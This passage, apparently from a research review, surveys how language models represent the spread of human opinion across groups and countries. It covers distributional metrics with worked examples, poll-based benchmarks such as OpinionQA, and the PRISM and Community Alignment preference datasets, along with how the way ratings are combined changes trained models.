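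The other experiment used 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial from the European Court of Human Rights. Models whose weights were closer to the court's were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85, so checking outputs alone would have ranked the models in much the same order. Measuring the process separately is reasonable in principle, but the case for it still lacks an example in which the models are competent.

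The results were more informative when Weller and Barkett described the organisation's weights to the models. On the court cases, Claude Haiku 4.5's similarity rose from −0.06 to about 0.63. On the credit cases, the models relied more on legitimate signals such as the applicant's checking account, but four of the five relied less on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, a factor that had influenced the original decisions. That change would be a failure under a faithfulness score, but it may be what a modern lender would want. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models were resisting discrimination or were simply bad at adopting the policy.

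### Do group labels produce stereotypes?

Zhao and colleagues' measure of fit counts only a group's most common answer. If 51 per cent of a group hold a view, a model that expresses it every time gets a perfect score, even though it never expresses the views of the other 49 per cent. This is part of a wider objection to steering by group label, which is that labels understate the differences within a group and exaggerate the differences between groups.

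*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. When told to speak as a member of a group, the models gave less varied answers than real members on nearly every measure. For some groups, the models' answers were also closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

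Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text, in which authors seldom state their own identity and outsiders write much of the text that names a group. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real group members, but didn't make them fully match. Making the output more random didn't restore the variety of human answers before the text became incoherent.

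Later work suggests that the problem persisted in later models. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that five models gave less varied answers for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas than for personas from other ethnic groups, and used more words that marked the group out.

Chen and colleagues measured exaggeration directly by calculating how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. The share is 0 per cent if knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer and 100 per cent if the group fully determines it. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' simulated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so greater capability did not solve the problem.

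Some of this exaggeration could come from the format. A model that sees only a person's demographics and must name one answer may sensibly pick the most common one, which makes every group look uniform. But the exaggeration persisted when the researchers asked for a probability for each answer, so the format can't explain all of it. The gender-role result is also extreme. For most models, the median excess was 3 to 14 percentage points.

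One reply is to give the model a richer profile than a bare label. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, simulated 300 respondents per country and measured how much the countries differed, with the real difference set at 100 per cent. Prompts that named only the country produced 184 to 501 per cent. Detailed profiles, which added beliefs, personality and lifestyle, produced only 14 to 59 per cent. (The scale makes errors look large: stretching the real gaps by half gives a score of about 240 per cent.)

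The detailed profiles usually matched each country's answers more closely than the bare labels did, but they understated the differences between countries, which the labels had exaggerated. Chae and colleagues drew the profiles' traits from the same list for every country, which may explain some of the understatement. Profiles that followed each country's real mix of traits might do better.

Another approach is to condition the model on what individuals have said or chosen. Wu and Bodhwani argue that such records let the model represent differences within a group and real similarities between groups. Agarwal and colleagues offer some support with a matched comparison for India, in which examples based on real respondents' answers reduced the error by 18.1 per cent, against 7.0 per cent for examples based on invented personas. However, the target was a national average, so this doesn't show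 that the model preserved disagreement among Indians. Individual histories are also expensive to collect, although developers may be able to infer some of them without human labels. Post-training also often makes models worse at using them.

A test should include control questions on which the groups agree, whichever description the model receives. If the unsteered model already matches everyone on such a question, steering can only leave $\Delta_g$ at zero or make it negative. Chen and colleagues counted how often a model showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points between groups that really differed by 10 or less. On questions from the World Values Survey, this happened in 28 per cent of the comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in up to 41 per cent for other models. In one case, people with different levels of education differed by under 5 points on whether the government should provide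 for everyone, but the gap in the model's answers was 74 points.

Questions on which groups agree are easy to leave out because they don't seem to show what makes a group distinctive. Zhao and colleagues removed questions from their training data when all the groups being compared had the same top answer. The remaining data therefore had no examples of those groups all agreeing.

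## How is a match with a population's spread of opinion measured?

Distributional pluralism is stricter than matching a group's most common answer, because the model has to give every answer as often as the reference population does. In symbols, Sorensen and colleagues' standard is

$$P_M(y \mid x) \approx P_H(y \mid x),$$

where $P_M$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_H$ is the share of people who give that answer.

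Measuring the match requires knowing how many people give each answer. Nobody has collected that data for most open-ended questions, so researchers rely mainly on multiple-choice polls. The standard also applies regardless of what the answers are. If a tenth of the population holds a cruel view, a perfectly matched model produces that view a tenth of the time, unless the developer rules it out on other grounds.

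### Turning two sets of percentages into a distance

The simplest measure is total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and halves the result:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

In the car-free streets example, residents split 50/30/20. Suppose a model's answers split 70/20/10. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the total variation distance is 0.2. A fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents' split.

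Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}.$$

Here the midpoint is 60/25/15. For the residents, the sum is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.15} \approx 0.030.$$

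The same calculation for the model gives 0.033, so the divergence is about 0.032. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, or about 0.18. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the divergence would be 0.022 and the distance 0.15. A published figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state whether it is the divergence or the distance and which logarithm base they used, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend.

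Comparing the residents directly with the model, using $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, gives infinity whenever the model assigns zero probability to an answer that a resident chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because the midpoint always gives such an answer some probability.

### Polls as targets

Two datasets from 2023 established polls as targets. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, on topics from guns to personal relationships. The dataset gives the distribution of answers among all respondents and among 60 demographic groups, and uses Pew's survey weights to correct for people the sample over- or under-represents.

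To compare a model with these people, the researchers showed it each question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token. They excluded any option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

They avoided total variation because many survey answers have an order. If every respondent says "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" and one that always says "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1, although the first is clearly closer. Santurkar and colleagues used Wasserstein distance instead, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. With $N$ options, their alignment score for a question is

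$$1 - \frac{W(P, Q)}{N - 1}.$$

On a four-option scale, the first model is one step away and scores 0.67, while the second is three steps away and scores 0.

None of the nine models tested, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, matched the American public's opinions well. Even the least typical of the 60 groups was closer to the national distribution than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change, and all of them represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but the disparities between groups remained.

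The second dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, extended the approach to other countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, combined 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance and tested one Anthropic model. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still be far from all of these. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it.

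Naming a country moved the model's answers closer to that country's overall, sometimes by relying on a stereotype. About 31 per cent of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of 74 per cent when asked how a Russian would respond. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

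Those models are long obsolete, but *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) found a similar geographical pattern in newer ones. It compared them with people in 66 countries on 144 World Values Survey questions, using Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. On a four-option question, that score would mean the model's answers had to move by about 0.4 of a step on average to match people's answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar.

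The finding about language did change. Across ten countries, matching the language to the country improved alignment in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. Asking in Chinese instead of English, for instance, raised the models' average alignment with Chinese respondents from 0.81 to 0.84. The finding might have changed because the models were better, or because the researchers used the survey's own translations, whereas Durmus and colleagues had used a model to translate. The researchers also obtained the models' distributions differently, by asking the models to write down percentages.

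### Three ways of reading a model's distribution

Both 2023 studies use the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters. The alternatives are to sample the model's answer repeatedly and count how often it picks each option, or to ask the model to estimate the percentages itself.

The choice of method can reverse a study's conclusion. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared several methods on questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about which books people would like to read. Instead of asking a model the same question repeatedly, one method had it write 30 answers in a row, as if sampling 30 members of a group. The results below are average total variation distances from the real groups' answers, so lower is better.

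| | Option probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

A baseline that gives every option an equal share would score 0.363. GPT-4 did much worse than this baseline when judged by its option probabilities, and was the worst of the three models. It easily beat the baseline when judged by its stated percentages, and was then the best of the three. On the two American datasets, these percentages were also slightly more accurate than people's guesses about how American groups would answer (0.204 against 0.250), though people are known to be poor at guessing the views of their political opponents.

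A model that writes 30 answers in a row can see its earlier answers and balance them, so this differs slightly from repeated sampling. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran separate trials in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and it answered A in all 200 trials. When asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30.

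The same thing happened with real opinions. On 100 OpinionQA questions, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 demographic profiles and collected one answer for each. The combined answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the Pew results, while a single request for percentages got within 0.22. When they asked the same question of the same profile 50 times, the answer never changed in 57 per cent of cases. Each profile listed only six traits, such as age, race and party, and people who share those traits don't all agree, even though any one of them might well give the same answer 50 times.

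Stated percentages and option probabilities can disagree even about which answer is most popular. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the two for three models that they had asked to answer as people from particular countries. The top answer differed on 37 per cent of World Values Survey questions. The stated percentages had better alignment scores, at 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80, but their top answers were no closer to the public's on the whole. Their advantage came from spreading the answers out more realistically. (A flat spread can also score well for a country the model knows little about, if people there happen to be evenly divided.)

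Option probabilities and repeated samples may be closer to each other. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared the two to validate its method and found that they closely tracked each other on World Values Survey questions. This is expected if the model answers with a single letter, since sampling draws from those probabilities, but the two may differ when models write freely. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had models answer 59 economic questions from Pew in their own words and used another model to sort the responses into the survey's options. The answers from the post-trained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 were 0.427 away from the real distributions on average, while its estimates of the percentages were only 0.185 away. The estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, were 0.142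 away.

Other comparisons also favour stated percentages. *SimBench* (2025) found that they beat token probabilities for every post-trained model it tested. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that they beat sampled answers for most general-purpose models. An exception was Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, which ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated percentages.

The right method depends on the claim. Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism by how likely a model is to give each response, so testing for it requires sampling answers or reading their probabilities. A model that estimates a poll perfectly but gives every user the majority's answer does not meet this definition, though it could still be useful for forecasting the poll. A developer who needs simulated respondents could also ask the model for the percentages and use ordinary software to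 draw answers at random in those proportions, as Meister and colleagues suggest.

### What a good average can hide

Matching a population's overall split of opinion is weak evidence that a model matches the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical case, where a model swaps the 80 and 20 per cent support of two equal groups, the total variation distance is 0 for the population and 0.6 for each group. A model that ignored the groups and always split its answers evenly would also have a distance of 0 for the population, but only 0.3 for each group. The population distance therefore cannot distinguish a model that ignores the groups from one that is twice as far from each group's opinions.

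Language models sometimes get the direction of a gap between groups wrong. Jang and colleagues compared simulated Democrats and Republicans with real ones on 50 questions. The gap between the simulated parties had the same sign as the real gap on only 64 per cent of questions. On the rest, it was reversed or absent. When the researchers varied the wording and the order of the options from one profile to the next, the share with the same sign rose to 76 per cent.

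A small distance can also hide a missing opinion. Suppose people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model splits 70/30/0. The total variation distance between the two is 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. A model that splits 60/30/10 is also at a distance of 0.1 from the population, and it gives all three answers.

Jensen–Shannon distance does separate these two models, at about 0.24 and 0.10. But a model could also reach 0.24 by getting the proportions further wrong without dropping any answer, so the distance alone doesn't show that an answer is missing. It is safer to report the model's probability for each minority answer. Estimating these probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples, because a small sample can miss a rare answer by chance.

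### Are differences between countries flattened or exaggerated?

Even separate scores for each country can miss a change in how much countries differ. Cultural Divergence Preservation, the measure behind Chae and colleagues' results on simulated respondents, tests for this directly. For each question, it averages the countries' distributions with equal weight and calculates each country's Jensen–Shannon divergence from that average. The mean over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence, CD, and the final score is

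$$\text{CDP} = \frac{\text{CD}_{\text{simulated}}}{\text{CD}_{\text{human}}} \times 100\%.$$

A CDP score below 100 per cent indicates flattening, and one above 100 per cent indicates exaggeration. The scale magnifies both. For example, if support for a policy is 80 per cent in one country and 20 per cent in another, and a model puts it at 60 and 40, the model's gap is a third of the real one, but its CDP is only about 10 per cent.

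Chae and colleagues altered the human data to show why ordinary distances overlook flattening. In the World Values Survey data, they moved every country a fifth of the way towards the average, which removed 38 per cent of the divergence between countries. The resulting error was only 0.5 per cent of the median error of real simulations. Making all the countries identical raised it to only 9.3 per cent. The simulations' typical errors were more than ten times as large as the differences between countries, so a method could erase those differences with little effect on its score.

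The two kinds of score can therefore favour different methods. With Qwen3.5-27B, detailed profiles gave the best match to individual countries on the World Values Survey, with an average divergence of 0.085, but kept only 27 per cent of the divergence between countries. Profiles expanded from one-line personas matched individual countries less closely, at 0.123, but kept 61 per cent. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in training. Fine-tuning models on cultural data brought them closer to the corresponding human groups but made their answers vary less from one culture to another.

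Chae and colleagues acknowledge that CDP measures how far countries are from the average but ignores the direction. If the two groups in the reversal example were countries, the model that swapped them would score exactly 100 per cent. A good CDP score is therefore reassuring only if the distance for each country is also small, or at least if there is evidence that the model puts the countries in the right order.

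### Error in the human percentages

The survey percentages are also estimates. If a model matched the true 50/30/20 split on car-free streets exactly, its total variation distance from a random sample of 1,000 residents would still average about 0.02, because the sample would differ slightly from the city. The average would be about 0.05 with 100 residents and about 0.10 with 30. Meister and colleagues found an average of 0.115 when they drew 30 answers at random from real survey distributions.

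Sampling errors don't cancel out over many questions, because a distance can never be negative. On average, they make a model look further from a group than it is, and the effect is larger for smaller groups. The World Values Survey has more than 1,000 respondents per country, so the problem is modest for national totals. But part of an apparent failure to represent a small minority may arise because pollsters reached few of that group's members.

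Survey weights make a sample more representative but less precise than its size suggests. If half of 1,000 respondents count three times as much as the other half, the sample is only about as informative as 800 equally weighted people. Santurkar and colleagues used survey weights, as did *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia. Durmus and colleagues counted every respondent equally. The choice doesn't always matter much. In Chae and colleagues' World Values Survey data, applying weights changed the divergence between countries' human responses by less than 1 per cent.

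A larger sample would not fix an outdated survey. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared their models with answers from 2019, although the models had learned from text written as late as 2024 or 2025, so some of the measured error may be a real change in public opinion. Differences in translation or in how interviewers reached people can also look like differences between countries.

Researchers can estimate the random part of the error by resampling the respondents many times and recalculating the score. Chae and colleagues did this 2,000 times for each combination of model and survey. With detailed profiles, the flattening was too large for sampling error to explain in seven of the eight combinations, all except Llama-2-13B on a personality test.

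## What do PRISM and similar datasets record, and from whom?

Polls show how opinions are distributed across a population, but not how people want a model to respond when they raise a subject in their own words. Researchers collect that information in preference datasets by asking people to judge models' responses. Developers train models on the same kind of data, so the choice of raters and responses can affect both the model and any measurement of it.

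For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They collected the data in November and December 2023. Participants first completed a survey, and 1,396 of them then talked to language models.

### The survey

The survey covered demographics, experience with language models and personal values. Participants also wrote two to five sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave, which the researchers call a "constitution". The most common adjective in the constitutions was "factual". When the survey asked what else mattered to them, some people wanted an AI that seemed human and others wanted one that never pretended to be human. One person asked for responses that reflect Western cultural norms, and another for sensitivity to indigenous views. The constitutions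 seem fairly stable, since 530 participants returned about two years later for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and 92 per cent of them still endorsed what they had written.

Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of various qualities. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16, so nearly everyone valued them. Participants disagreed more about whether a model should be aligned with their values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. Those answers roughly followed a bell curve, which would put about one person in six below 28 and one in six above 80.

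Some people near the middle may have had no opinion on such an abstract question. But the result suggests that quite a few people don't want a model to share their outlook. People can disagree about whether a model should reflect values at all, as well as about which ones.

### The conversations

The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. In unguided conversations, participants could talk about anything. In values-guided conversations, they chose a topic that was important to them or represented their values. In controversy-guided conversations, they chose a topic that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about.

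Participants began each conversation with a message, such as "Does God exist?" Four models, chosen at random from 21, responded, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation alone, offering two versions of each later response for the participant to rate. At the end, participants rated how well that model had done, explained why they chose it and described what an ideal conversation would have looked like. The final dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

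PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. Earlier datasets often couldn't be linked to profiles or had few raters. In an early Anthropic dataset, 28 people, all in the United States, supplied more than 80 per cent of the feedback. If a model trained on such data favours one side of a dispute, an outsider can't easily tell whether the raters did too. Profiles let researchers compare groups, correct for an unbalanced sample or train a model on one person's preferences.

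Most preference datasets record which of two responses a person judged better. Kirk and colleagues used a scale because it also records how much better. Someone who scores two responses 90 and 85 and someone who scores them 90 and 10 would look identical in a pairwise dataset. Researchers can also convert scores into rankings later, but not the reverse. But a slider is harder to use consistently, and one person's 70 may be another person's 50.

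The data allow a rough check on this. In 44 cases, a participant rated identical responses to the same message, and the scores differed by only 5.8 points on average. In 40 cases, different participants rated the same response to the same message, and the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35.4 points. This contrast is weaker evidence that people want different things than it first appears. The first figure comes almost entirely from identical texts that appeared side by side, which makes it easy to score them consistently. Many of the shared messages were also greetings. Eight people rated "Hello! How can I assist you today?" in reply to a hello, and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. They probably didn't disagree deeply about that sentence, so some of the 35-point gap must come from how people use the slider.

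### Three case studies

In the first case study, the researchers asked who raises which topics. They sorted the opening messages into 22 topics by similarity of meaning, leaving about 30 per cent unsorted. They then tested whether each demographic group was more or less likely than a comparison group to raise each topic, controlling for the type of conversation. Of the 638 associations tested, 73 were statistically significant, compared with about six expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity than men did, and people over 55 asked more about elections and travel than people under 25. People from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

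These differences are real, but they don't help much to predict what a particular person will ask. Demographics and conversation type together explained an average of 3 per cent of the variation in whether someone raised a topic. People from different backgrounds also often asked the same thing. Of the 14 people who asked, in almost exactly those words, whether God exists, half were religious.

In the second case study, the researchers examined whether different people prefer different models. Using a balanced set of 6,669 conversations, they turned the opening ratings into contests between pairs of models and counted scores within five points of each other as a tie. They then ranked the models with a method related to the one Google developed for ranking web pages. The method is a random walk from model to model. Each step draws a challenger at random and moves to it with a probability equal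 to the share of contests the challenger wins against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

The ranking of models depended on whose ratings were counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings were used, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. But the researchers found that with random samples of 100 people, the top ten models came out almost even. PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, so chance could easily account for the changes in those regions. The ranking also changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did very well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. This effect is easier to believe because it is based on over 2,000 conversations of each type.

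Ratings also depend on style. Other things being equal, a refusal lowered a response's score by about 9 points, line breaks lowered it by about 11, and an extra 100 characters raised it by nearly 3. The style features tested explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores, so values could still explain much of the rest, but people may prefer a model for reasons other than its views.

The third case study looked at how the choice of raters changes who is well served. The researchers drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the American sample and used each group's average ratings to select one of the 21 models. They calculated how the full American sample, and particular groups within it, had rated the selected model. Smaller groups were more likely to select a model that the full sample rated poorly. The models selected by groups of 100 men also served the full sample worse than those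 selected by mixed groups of 100.

Groups of 100 white people chose models that were slightly better for the American sample on average than those chosen by representative groups, but worse for the people in the sample who weren't white. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the all-white panel was better. The samples are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the groups may have differed in what they talked about as well as in what they liked. The exercise also selected among existing models, so it doesn't measure how much a model would change if a developer trained it on each group's ratings.

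No choice of raters could have led to a model that most people preferred. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

### Who is missing from PRISM

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but are spread unevenly across them. About 42 per cent were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, partly because the researchers wanted census-matched samples from those two countries. Nine were born in India, four in China and one in Brazil, and 23 countries have a single participant each. Regional labels can also mislead, because 91 of the 118 participants born in Africa were born in South Africa, and 94 per cent of the Middle Eastern group were born in Israel.

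The sample is also 65 per cent white, 59 per cent of participants have a university degree, and about half have no religion. It includes 31 Muslims and five Hindus. Everyone had to be fluent in English, and about 99 per cent of the text is in English. People who do paid online studies are also unlikely to be typical of their countries. The census-matched samples are better, but they match the census only on age, gender and ethnicity. After the researchers corrected them for remaining imbalances, they contained 243 British and 230 American participants.

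PRISM is also limited by its short responses. The researchers told the models to use about 50 words to keep length from swaying the ratings and to avoid tiring participants. Most models exceeded this, but responses still averaged only 89 words. This leaves little room for several views on abortion or immigration, so PRISM is weak evidence about whether people like responses that present a wide range of opinion.

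The models, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are long out of date. Researchers can still reuse the survey answers and opening messages with newer models, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did for OvertonBench. The ratings are harder to reuse because they are judgements of responses that current models might not give.

### Raters can't prefer a view that no model offers

Raters can only choose between the candidate responses they are shown, and a larger, more representative group of raters would not fix this. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best secular response. The dataset will then record a preference for secular comfort, and a model trained on it will not learn what the rater wanted.

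Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, where they studied how often it happens. They surveyed about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four responses. Two took opposite sides on some dimension of values, one was balanced, and one was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3.

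The main analysis used two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular and rational values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. Each choice scored 1 if it was at the secular or self-expression end, 0 if it was at the opposite end and 0.5 if it was in the middle. Each person's score was the average of their choices.

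In every country, people's scores were spread widely around the middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the responses. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expression corner, which held only 41 per cent of the people's scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores shifted towards traditional and survival values.

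The 41 per cent figure probably overstates the difference between people and models. Each person's score was based on about 14 relevant requests across both dimensions, and each model's on about 42, so people's scores would vary more by chance even if their preferences were identical. The main analysis also left out every choice of the default Llama response, the only model-written option not meant to represent a particular value. But neither point explains why nearly all the models were in the same corner, and that clustering is what matters for the candidate problem.

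Using several models or more randomness doesn't reliably broaden the range of values expressed. When a model wrote four independent responses to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, and survival values 30 per cent of the time, averaged across models. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's word choice more random, varied the wording but didn't consistently bring in more values.

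Zhang and colleagues proposed negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set of candidates makes similar responses less likely. They did this by giving a model a single instruction to write four responses together that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 per cent and the share with a survival response to 53 per cent, although they hadn't mentioned either value in the instruction.

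They then tested whether this made preferences easier to learn, using three sets of candidate responses to PRISM's opening messages. The first set was PRISM's original responses from 21 models, the second was responses that Llama 3.3 had written independently, and the third was responses that Llama 3.3 had written together so that they would differ. For each set, GPT-4o acted as a rater who always favoured one value, such as tradition, and the researchers used its choices to train new versions of two Llama models.

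Models fine-tuned on either set of independent responses expressed the chosen value better than their original versions only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the varied responses did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Varied responses from one model were therefore more useful for this training than independent responses from 21 models. GPT-4o chose the responses and graded the results, and on hand-labelled examples it was right 86 per cent of the time on one dimension and 78 per cent on the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PRISM's responses contain too little contrast to teach these values, but weaker evidence that a person who held these values would like the resulting model.

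The same method produced the candidates for Community Alignment, a dataset that the researchers collected separately from the survey, with different people:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they are from | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
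| First candidates | Up to four models, independently | Three written to differ, plus a default Llama response |
| Judgement | A score for each response | The best of four |
| Prompts with at least ten raters | None by design | 2,582 |

The last row matters for measuring disagreement. In PRISM, people wrote their own messages, so researchers have to find cases where several people happened to ask the same thing. Community Alignment had at least ten people judge the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which shows directly how a group divides. Raters also explained 44 per cent of their choices. But the dataset doesn't record how strongly people preferred one response to another, and it covers five countries in depth instead of many thinly.

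The range of values in the varied candidates also depends on what the model treats as diverse. Even with the new method, about 40 per cent of the sets in the earlier test had no traditional response and 47 per cent had no survival response. Outlooks that the researchers didn't test for may be even rarer.

### How the handling of ratings changes a trained model

After collecting ratings, developers still have to decide whose to use and how to combine them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varied these decisions and measured how the trained models changed. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom read five responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive. Participants rated each response from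 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed on any given quality about 85 per cent of the time.

The groups differed in what they saw in the responses. Men rated them as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. (The percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating and not a difference in average scores.)

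The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings produced responses 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings, or on white rather than Black participants' ratings, produced responses about 5 points more emotionally aware. The effects are small but statistically significant, so the choice of raters does affect the model's responses.

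It is harder to say whether any of these models is better, because GPT-4o-mini scored them all by the same standard of toxicity and emotional awareness. The groups had already shown that they understood these qualities differently. A model trained on conservatives' ratings might score lower with GPT-4o-mini, and conservatives might still find it emotionally aware. To find out, the researchers would have needed members of each group to rate the models trained on their own group's feedback and on the other's.

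The rating scale also affected toxicity. Training on the five-point ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged the ratings into three levels and 0.198 when they merged them into two. This supports recording intensity, as PRISM does. But nobody in the study used a two-point scale, and the two-level version left out neutral ratings, so its smaller reduction may be partly due to having less data.

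How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The poor result for unanimous ratings is weak support for this, because requiring unanimity discards about 85 per cent of the responses. Comparing keeping every rating with keeping one per response has a similar problem, because keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many examples.

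Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per response, but averaging did much better, almost as well as keeping every rating. An average doesn't preserve a dissenting opinion, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give the same result as three 3s. It does keep some of the strength of people's judgements, including the dissenter's, so the benefit may come mostly from finer-grained ratings. Lower toxicity is also a different goal from a wider range of views, and the study didn't test whether the models trained on every rating expressed more of what the dissenters thought.

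## Can a language model judge whether other models cover people's views?

The most direct way to learn whether an answer represents people is to ask them, but this takes time and money. Each person can rate only a few answers, and a developer who changes a model has to find people and ask again. For *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total. Many research groups could afford that once, but few could afford it for every version of a model. Asking people is impossible during reinforcement learning, when the training algorithm needs a score for several answers to each of thousands of prompts.

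Researchers often use judge models, which score answers in place of people. A judge may check whether an answer contains a particular view, pick the more pluralistic of two answers, or predict how a given person would rate an answer. Each of these judgments is correct only if it matches what people think, but the judge learned what people think from much the same text as the models it grades.

### Four kinds of circularity

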